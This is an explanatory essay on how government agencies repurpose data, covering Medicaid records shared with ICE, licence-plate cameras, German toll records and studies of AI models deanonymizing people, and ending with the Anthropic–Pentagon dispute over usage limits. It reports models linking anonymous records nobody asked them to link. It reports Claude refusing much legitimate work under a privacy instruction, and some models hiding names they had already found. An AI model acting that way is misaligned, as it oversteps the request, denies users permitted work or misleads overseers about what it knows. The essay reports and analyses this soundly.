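The states use federal money to run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. The federal office that oversees it had long said it used patients' information only to run its health programmes. ICE's policy since at least 2013 had been not to use the data for immigration enforcement, and the government had publicised this to patients. But in June 2025 the Medicaid office began sharing data with ICE. A formal agreement in July gave ICE access to systems with records on more than 78 million people, according to the states' complaint, as summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

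Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of data from the 20 states that had sued. He called the change a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal" in his August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He objected that the agencies had broken with a policy that patients, doctors and states relied on, without weighing the harm or considering whether ICE could make do with less data. He did not hold that sharing was illegal in itself.

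The agencies then published their reasons, and in December Chhabria let part of the sharing resume. His second ruling, again titled *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), relied on an immigration statute under which information held by any federal agency on the identity and location of non-citizens "shall be made available" on request. As in Singapore, an older law let others override a promise officials had made. Chhabria had already doubted in August that the Medicaid office could have kept its policy against ICE's wishes.

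In the 22 states that had sued by then, the December order let ICE obtain only the immigration status, address, phone number, birth date and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. If the office could not separate these people's data from other patients', it could not share any of it. The health research group KFF had warned that data like those available to researchers do not allow this separation, Fortune (2026) reports. The court set no limits in the other 28 states, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026).

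The Medicaid office broke the order within weeks. On 7 January 2026 it sent ICE a file on millions of people, many of them in the country legally, and ICE passed the data to Palantir, whose software its agents use. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes the attempts to stop the sharing and delete the data. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. The Medicaid office later sent the same file again by mistake, while preparing data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it, searched more widely a day later, and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not easily promise it had found every variation of the file. Palantir told NPR that it had deleted the data.

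Chhabria ruled on 3 September that ICE also could not have Medicaid data on people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to work out terms for data on others with temporary permission to stay, such as people who came to the country as children. But the same month, a New York judge refused to stop the health department from sharing aid recipients' information because the non-profits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports.

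### Fraud control and enforcement

Officials defend the Medicaid transfers partly as fraud control, saying that addresses and contact details help to identify people in the country unlawfully who might be receiving benefits (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026). But the Medicaid office can check a patient's immigration status and stop payments without telling deportation officers where the patient lives. A Medicaid record also does not prove fraud, because the programme pays for emergency treatment of people who would qualify if not for their immigration status.

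The enforcement argument is stronger. Immigration law generally requires non-citizens to report their address, so ICE says it is only obtaining what it should already know. It would also be odd for one office to search for a man whom a judge has ordered to leave while another writes to him every month. ICE therefore gave immigrants' reliance on the old promises "little to no weight". But hospitals and the tax office had also relied on those promises, because they need people to seek treatment for tuberculosis and declare their wages whatever their immigration status. In August Chhabria found that the agencies had ignored the harm that abandoning the promises could do to this work. By December they had discussed it in writing. That satisfied a lenient legal standard, which did not require him to decide whether they had struck the right balance.

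### Flock's licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, sells towns and police forces cameras that photograph passing cars and record each number plate with the time and place. It normally deletes the records after 30 days. A town typically buys the cameras to find stolen cars and decides which other forces may search its data. If it joins the national lookup, its officers and those of all other members can search each other's cameras. This helps police find stolen cars that have left town. But the council that approved the cameras has no authority over a deputy in another state who searches them, possibly to enforce a law that the town's own state rejects.

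Flock logged each search in the records of every network it covered, so one town's log could show searches from across the country. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used the log of Danville, Illinois, to identify more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with an apparent immigration purpose. ICE had no contract with Flock. The site also reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who, according to the log, "had an abortion". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records released later showed that his office had opened a death investigation over the foetus.

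Illinois already banned the use of license plate data to enforce immigration law or other states' abortion laws. In August 2025 a state audit found that Flock had let the federal border agency search Illinois cameras under a pilot project. The company paused its federal pilots and began to block searches that mentioned immigration or abortion in states that forbid them. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that limits the purposes for which police can search plate records and requires them to delete the records after 21 days.

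The filter depends on what an officer types as the reason. An officer who once wrote "immigration" can write "investigation" instead, so a fall in flagged searches would not prove that immigration searches had fallen. Virginia's deletion rule does not depend on officers' honesty. Access to the data also depends on each network's settings. Researchers at the University of Washington found in October 2025 that at least eight police forces in Washington State had shared data directly with the Border Patrol, and that the patrol had searched at least ten other networks without the forces' explicit permission.

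### The tools that join the records

ICE agents use a Palantir app called ELITE to find the addresses of non-citizens who may be subject to deportation. According to 404 Media, the app draws on several sources, including health department data, and scores how likely each address is to be current. One agent compared it to Google Maps and testified in an Oregon court that officers would choose areas where it shows more people. The app therefore supplies both names for arrests and the kind of small-area density map that the US army obtained from the Census Bureau in 1942. It also weakens the separation between data sources, because an agent who sees a pin on a map has little reason to ask whether the address came from a visa form or a hospital visit.

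Another app, Mobile Fortify, lets agents photograph someone's face in the street and search for it among about 200 million images. Border officers took some of those images for one-to-one checks that travellers matched their passports, and the app now uses them in one-to-many searches. According to a government privacy document that 404 Media obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the agency would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

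Even if the software wrongly matched two faces only once in a billion comparisons, about 18% of searches for someone not in the collection would produce a false match. Representative Bennie Thompson said ICE had told his committee that agents could trust a match over a birth certificate. If so, a citizen would have no quick way to correct an error.

### Do people stay away?

The best measurements come from earlier enforcement. Under Secure Communities, a programme that began in 2008, the fingerprints that local jails sent to the FBI for criminal checks also went to immigration officials. Counties joined at different times, so the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang could compare those already in the programme with those still outside it. They found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to claim food stamps or sign up for subsidised health insurance, even though they could not be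 deported. The drop was largest in households that also included non-citizens, and there was little drop in cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials. In an earlier study, the economist Tara Watson found that tougher immigration enforcement reduced Medicaid enrolment among non-citizens' children, including children who were citizens.

Neither study isolates the effect of taking data from a clinic or tax office. Secure Communities also led to more deportations, and people may have feared the arrests rather than the data sharing. Simple comparisons of enrolment before and after 2025 have the same problem, because street arrests rose at the same time. The December order allows a better test, because it protected Medicaid data in 22 states but not the other 28. A researcher could check whether enrolment among citizen children of immigrants fell more in the unprotected states.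 The result would still underestimate the effect if frightened parents did not know whether their state was protected.

The best-known estimate of the effect on taxes comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, which forecast in 2025 that the IRS agreement could cost the government about $313 billion over ten years as immigrants stopped filing or moved into cash work. The forecast depends on an assumption about how many would do so, a number nobody had yet observed.

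### Germany's closed toll records

Since 2005 Germany has charged lorries by the distance they drive on motorways. Devices in the cabs record their routes, and cameras on gantries check number plates, so the system holds much of the information police would want about a lorry's movements. The original toll act of 2002 limited the use of the data to toll collection. In 2003 a court in Gummersbach nevertheless allowed investigators to obtain toll data in a stolen lorry case, reasoning that the act did not rule out the ordinary powers of criminal procedure.

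Parliament closed that gap in 2004 by adding a sentence that forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize the data under any other law. TraceTogether had no such exemption. Prosecutors tried again, but a court in Magdeburg refused them in 2006. Interior minister Wolfgang Schäuble had proposed opening the data for serious crimes after a killing at a motorway car park in 2005, and the head of the federal police renewed the demand in 2013. Neither succeeded, and the ban was still in the act in 2025.

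Barring police from toll records can make serious crimes harder to solve. Between 2008 and 2013 a lorry driver fired more than 700 shots at other vehicles on German motorways, and toll records might have shown who had been on each stretch of road. Without them, the federal police had to set up plate readers along his likely routes, compare the results with phone data, and wait for him to shoot again before they could catch him. The toll records stayed closed, but in 2021 parliament gave investigators a separate power, under rules written for policing, to scan plates on public roads for a limited time in serious cases. It required them to immediately delete any plates that did not match.

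## Why general-purpose AI is easier to repurpose than a database

Officials only have to write a different instruction to put a general-purpose AI model to a new use. With older data systems, they usually had to change the system itself. German statisticians had to add "race" to the 1939 census, and the EU needed two years to prepare Eurodac, its asylum database, to store names and facial images.

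| System | What a new use requires | Example | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | A new question and a new count | Germany records "race" in 1939 | Everyone who fills in the form |
| Card index | A new sort, or a mark on each card | Dutch inspectorate prepares to search by surname in 1942 | The clerks who do the work |
| Database | A new field, link or search function | Eurodac gains names and faces in 2026 | Engineers, and legislators if the law must change |
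| General-purpose model | A new instruction | A user types a sentence | Whoever reads the log, if anyone does |

Some databases are also easy to repurpose. Singapore's police needed no new software to obtain contact-tracing data, and Israel's government gave the Shin Bet's phone-tracking system a new task overnight. Both systems already held the information the new users wanted. A general-purpose model makes the most difference when the information is in the files but nobody has sorted it into fields.

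A hypothetical housing office logs repairs by address, fault and date. Nobody can search that database for undeclared lodgers, because it has no field for them. But the office also keeps tenants' letters, and in one, a tenant writes that the boiler fails whenever a cousin showers before his night shift. A model that summarises these letters for the repair team can also list the tenants who seem to have a lodger, if someone asks it to.

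### Barriers that fall and barriers that remain

The lodger example shows how a model can make up for a missing field by inferring the entry from text. Researchers measured this ability before testing whether models could name people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts Robin Staab and colleagues' finding that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from what they wrote online. Yuntao Du and colleagues later reported 85–92% accuracy for a system that extracted such details from pseudonymous accounts.

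Incompatible formats also matter less. To link two databases, engineers have to work out which columns correspond and how each office writes a date. Even the difference between "Street" and "St" could cause the program that matched addresses for ICE to fail. A language model can usually match the two, and it can compare a letter with a form without anyone first converting them to a common layout. It also saves analysts' time, which used to limit how many files an agency could read.

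A model does not give its user access to data, so an agency that cannot obtain the toll records of German lorries cannot have a model read them. Running a model also takes computing power, though this is becoming less of an obstacle for states. *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Smaller users can often rely on their own machines, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier.

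A new instruction to an AI model does not give an agency new legal authority, but many legal checks, such as the American rules on routine uses and record matching, apply only when an agency discloses or links records. An office that asks a model a new question about files it already holds may do neither. Europe's purpose limitation rule covers the new question whatever the tool, but it can be enforced only if someone finds out that an official asked it.

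### The cost of reading a million files

Suppose an agency holds a file on each of one million people and wants to know who has relatives abroad. Each file has 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which companies price AI use), or about 7,000 words, and an AI model writes a 200-token answer for each. A blog post, *AI Is Getting Cheaper — Fast. Here's the Data* (2026), put the April price of OpenAI's GPT-5 at $1.25 per million tokens. For the answers, assume the $14 per million tokens that the website Live in the Future gives for the newer GPT-5.2. For comparison, assume that human readers manage 250 words a minute, cost $30 an hour and work 1,800 hours a year.

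| | Model | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Text to read | 10 billion tokens | 7 billion words |
| Reading | $12,500 | About 467,000 hours, or 259 years of full-time work |
| Writing answers | $2,800 | Not counted |
| Total | $15,300 | $14 million |

The model is about 900 times cheaper than the readers. Both AI prices come from informal sources and are months old, but even if the true price were ten times as high, the model would still cost about 1% as much as the readers.

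The price is also likely to fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later it cost $0.0004, which cut the cost of a million questions from about $300,000 to $400.

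If the 13-fold rate applied to reading files, the $15,300 job would cost about $1,200 after one year. That is a large assumption, because the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games. The decline also slows as a level of performance gets older, to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. At that rate, the job would cost about $3,300 after one year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of roughly 3-fold and 25-fold a year for two mathematics tests, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

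The example leaves out the cost of scanning paper files, securing the computers and checking the answers. An agency also cannot simply send secret files to a commercial service, and running a model on its own approved machines may cost more.

### One set of data, three requests

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when only the instruction changes. The study gave AI agents, which are models that can use software and work in several steps, 60 pairs of small invented tables, each with ten records and nine columns. One table in each pair was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. Agents received each pair with three different requests. The first was an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. The second asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third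 asked it to find a particular person in the anonymous one. The results table shows how often each model linked the right records.

| Request | o4-mini (OpenAI) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Changing the request, but not the data or software, raised GPT-5's rate from 13% to 85%. Claude usually made the link even when nobody had asked for it. An honest official who asked a harmless question could therefore receive an identification that the agency had no authority to make.

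The researchers then added an instruction to protect privacy. The instruction cut successful links to 2% for GPT-5 and 3% for Claude when the request was to find a particular person. But Claude also began to refuse legitimate work, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's share fell only from 87% to 82%.

The experiment cannot show how often an agent would succeed with a police database, which has millions of records, many nearly alike, and may not include the person. Ko and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which agents had to find one customer among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users from a few imprecise film ratings. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, an older statistical method at most 60%, and Claude 53%. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. When data are plentiful, a model's main advantage is that nobody has to write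 a special program.

### Object search that learned to recognise people

A model can sometimes do things its developers never planned. In *Emergent AI Surveillance*, Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025) studied software that could help police find every appearance of a particular object, such as a car or a bag, in hours of video. The software converts each object's image into a list of numbers, so that two images of the same car get similar lists. The researchers trained one version of a model on video clips that included about 1,800 people and another on clips with all the people removed. They tested whether each version could find further images of a given person.

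They scored the results from 0 to 100, where 100 means every correct match ranks above every wrong one. On video from the same source, the version trained on clips with people scored 88.7 and the version trained on clips without them scored 86.8. On low-resolution images typical of surveillance cameras, the scores were 34.7 and 33.8. Removing people from the training clips lowered both scores only slightly, presumably because the features that distinguish two bags also help distinguish two coats.

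Part of the ability may have come from earlier training, since the researchers started with a model that had already learned from other images. But a model they trained from scratch on images without people still scored 78.4 on the first test and 19.6 on the second. Song and Shmatikov had described such unplanned abilities in 2020 and called them overlearning. They found that attempts to remove sensitive information from a model often failed or made it much worse at its intended task.

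Nguyen and colleagues had more success with two safeguards. One excludes anything the software recognises as a person from the searchable index. The other trains the model to assign dissimilar numbers to different images of the same person.

| Safeguard | Score for finding people | Score for finding other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| People left out of the index | 4.4 | 89.0 |
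| Training to confuse images of people | 10.6 | 82.8 |
| Both | 1.7 | 82.0 |

The first safeguard works only if the software recognises people as people, which it may do less reliably for some groups. The researchers did not test this. An operator could presumably also switch the safeguard off. The second safeguard is harder to undo but easier to evade. It cut the score on the surveillance images to 0.6, but searching with only part of a person's image raised the score to 6.1.

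The software matches people largely by their clothing. Images of upper clothing alone scored 25.6 on the surveillance test, so a change of coat might defeat it. The software does not identify people by name, but police who can follow someone from camera to camera may not need a name. The researchers used public image collections and outlines that cut each person neatly out of the background. They did not test a police system, so it is unclear how well the software would work on an agency's own cameras.

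Not every model has such hidden abilities. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested whether models that estimate age from a face could also tell whether two photographs showed the same person. When each model was set to wrongly match 1% of pairs of different people, a face recognition model missed 0.23% of true matches on the easiest test, while the age estimators missed 27% to 95%. Marshalkin discloses that he works for the company that makes the best of those estimators.

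With an extra component trained on labelled faces, the best estimator missed only 2% on the easiest test, but still missed 67% when the photographs were up to 30 years apart. Two general-purpose vision models improved about as much. This matters less than it might seem, because an agency with labelled faces could train a face recognition model instead. The two studies are compatible, because one concerns faces and the other concerns whole figures in the same clothes. They suggest that buyers should test a model for unwanted abilities, since these can't be inferred from its stated purpose.

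### Naming people from what they write

Four times and places can be enough to identify a customer in phone records, and a job, a city and a hobby can be enough to identify someone from their writing. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the names and links, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours. A million attempts would cost $1 million to $4 million, far more than just reading the files.

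In another test, the researchers tried to match LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They set their system to answer only when its confidence was high enough for 99% of its answers to be right. It found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

These people had identified themselves in public, so they were probably easier to find than someone who was trying to hide. The system did worse on harder material, matching 2.8% of users at the same 99% standard when film discussions on Reddit were the only evidence. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

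Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested newer models. They had a model write an invented interview with each of 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and had web pages about their work. They then removed direct identifiers and asked 15 versions of AI models to name each person. The best five versions named between 47% and 48% of the people. Two of these used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a supplier.

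Web search was the main limit. The models usually recognised the right name when it appeared in the search results, but no version's searches returned it for more than 53% of the interviews. Cutting off the internet did not remove the risk, because three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people from their training alone.

Masking names gave little protection. Wen and Li ran standard masking software on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, and at least one still succeeded on 85% of them. The software removes names of people and places but leaves a description of an unusual career intact.

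Neither study shows how well a security agency would do. The agency's targets may have left fewer traces online than a person who answers strangers' questions on Reddit. But the agency may also hold phone, travel or tax records that the researchers lacked, which could identify people a web search would miss.

### Logs, refusals and errors

One advantage of these systems is that their use can be recorded more fully than a clerk's work. Nobody can reconstruct what a Dutch official was thinking as he looked through a drawer of cards, but an agency can store every instruction to a model and every search it makes. The stored searches can show an auditor what the answers leave out. When Wen and Li told the models to protect privacy, some withheld the name, but in 37% of those cases they had already found it.

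Logs help only if someone independent reads them and can recognise misuse. Lermen and colleagues doubt that suppliers could reliably detect their method, because it consists of ordinary steps such as summarising and ranking. If an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the supplier has no logs of its use.

Models can also refuse a request, which a database cannot do. In one test by Lermen and colleagues, an agent refused or gave no answer for 22 of the 33 scientists it was asked to identify from anonymised interviews. But refusal varies widely between models. Under Wen and Li's privacy instruction, two model versions never gave the correct name, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick named somebody in 139 of 143 interviews. The operator can also delete the instruction, and a large customer can ask for a model that refuses less often, as the Pentagon has done.

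Errors are the most serious practical limit. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two strongest, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of employees. Mistakes can also affect particular people. In Wen and Li's study, when a search found the right person but the model chose someone else, it usually named a real but unrelated individual.

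Even a low error rate matters when an agency is looking for something rare. Suppose the agency is looking for 1,000 of the million people in the cost example, and the model finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The model produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

A model can reduce false flags by answering only when it is very confident, though it then misses more people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their system could find about 9% of the people who could be matched, with 90% of its answers correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To do that, the system would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. They tested it on 5,000 such accounts, far too few to confirm a rate that low.

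Staff can also check the flags by hand. In the example, reading all 10,890 flagged files would take one person about 5,100 hours, or under three years, compared with 259 years to read everything. It would cost about $152,000, ten times as much as the model. Errors make the search more expensive but not impractical. An agency in a hurry might skip the check and treat all 10,890 people as suspects.

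## General-purpose AI in security agencies, 2017–2026

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Analysts could not watch all the footage from Iraq and Syria, so software would mark what deserved a closer look. Nine years later, a system that had grown out of the project included Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the American campaign against Iran.

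### From labelling video to proposing targets

Google supplied some of Maven's early software. It told its staff that the software only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses. Thousands of employees still signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. Palantir, whose software ICE uses to find people to deport, later built the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and helps staff choose targets and plan strikes. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

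Whether Maven drifted is debatable. Its founding memo aimed to speed up the military's use of machine learning and named drone video as the first task. The Pentagon can therefore argue that it authorised the wider system from the start. Google's employees, who had heard about video and non-offensive uses, could fairly say that the project had turned into something else.

Adding a general-purpose model made the system's uses harder to list in advance, and Anthropic did not know them all. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

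### Looser rules and wider access

In 2018, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that ban in February 2025. OpenAI's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, banned "military and warfare" uses, but the company removed those words in January 2024. Neither company needed anyone's consent to make these changes because each had written its own rules.

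In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes of AI agents for "a variety of mission areas", a mandate with almost no limits. The contracts, which The Intercept later obtained, mention intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. They also required the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls that a conflict of interest and would rather rely on independent assessments. Later versions added products whose descriptions the government redacted.

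Access widened just as quickly. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all service members Google's Gemini model for tasks such as research and writing documents. The platform could handle sensitive but unclassified information, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). A month later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models "at all classification levels".

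### The "any lawful use" clause

That order was part of an AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

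Under an ordinary usage policy, a customer must obey both the law and the supplier's narrower list of permitted uses. The clause removes that list, leaving only the law. For example, the American government maintains that it may buy people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A supplier could ordinarily forbid the use of its model to track Americans through such data. Under the clause, an agency may do so if it considers the tracking lawful, unless a court or Congress steps in. The permitted uses also expand whenever the law allows more, as they did for census answers when Congress passed the Second War Powers Act in 1942.

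Some less-noticed parts of the strategy matter just as much for drift. The digital and AI office may order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", and an office that refuses one of its data requests must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Separate files and slow approvals often keep one office's records from another, and the strategy treats both as obstacles.

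A good argument for the clause is that an army buying from several companies cannot easily plan around a different list of banned uses for each, and that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Defense One (2026) describes the result as holding AI to the legal standard the department applies to force in general, rather than a higher one. The argument is weaker for surveillance, where the law is often secret, untested in court or older than the technology.

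### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic and the Pentagon had begun arguing about this before the strategy appeared. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the facts, which are mostly undisputed. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them more uses than ordinary customers, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Throughout, it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

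Anthropic had no technical means of checking or enforcing these bans. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he wrote that AI made things possible "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Ko and colleagues later found something similar on a small scale, when Claude linked anonymous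 records to named people without being asked.

The government objected mainly to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The first complaint has some merit, since an officer under fire cannot wait for a company's approval. The second is weaker, because Michael named no attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

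On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth was proposing to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

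Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

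### One dispute, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, and sued in both on 9 March. The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March, noting that nobody had ever applied the designation to an American company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026)). In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company weighed less than having judges manage military technology during a war.

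The table compares the final California ruling with the appeals ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
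| Could Anthropic disrupt operations? | No, it has no access to an installed model | Yes, the limits it trains into Claude can stop a task |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference, since an American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary", but it does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Rita Lin, the California judge, gave weight to Hegseth's and Trump's public insults and to the friendly email of 4 March. She also found that the Pentagon had backed away from its main charge, that Anthropic had a secret way into its systems.

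Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the appeals majority, was more concerned about what Claude might do on its own. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down in the middle of an operation. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version rejected some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the California record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied.

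Katsas is right that a refusal can disrupt an operation, but every major supplier trains its models to refuse some requests. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If being a black box is enough for a designation, any of Anthropic's competitors could be designated too. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage by hostile states and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

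The trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk. On the other side, Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. The dispute was over whether it could also punish Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

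On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both rulings stand for now. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Lin made her block on the government's measures permanent and refused even a short delay. But the designation under the other law still keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

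### A slow exit

The Pentagon's technology chief gave its offices 180 days from 5 March, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Constantin reports that in September another official said the offices had moved about 90% of their classified AI work to other suppliers and would finish by the end of the month. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to identify targets in Iran during the phase-out.

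In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model skilled at finding security flaws, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using it. Lin pointed out that it was odd for the government to use a model from a company it suspected of sabotage.

The months it took to replace Claude also show how a supplier's right to withdraw its product can shrink once an army depends on it. Tillipman notes a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on.

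### OpenAI's terms, word by word

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons among the uses OpenAI would not allow, on their face the same bans Anthropic had just been punished for keeping. But the contract let the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", and its surveillance limits mostly restated existing law. For instance, it forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with" the laws and orders it cited.

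Users and employees protested, and on 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original text had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about how AI could enable legal surveillance (TechRadar).

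The amendment was an improvement, but how much it protects people depends on a few words.

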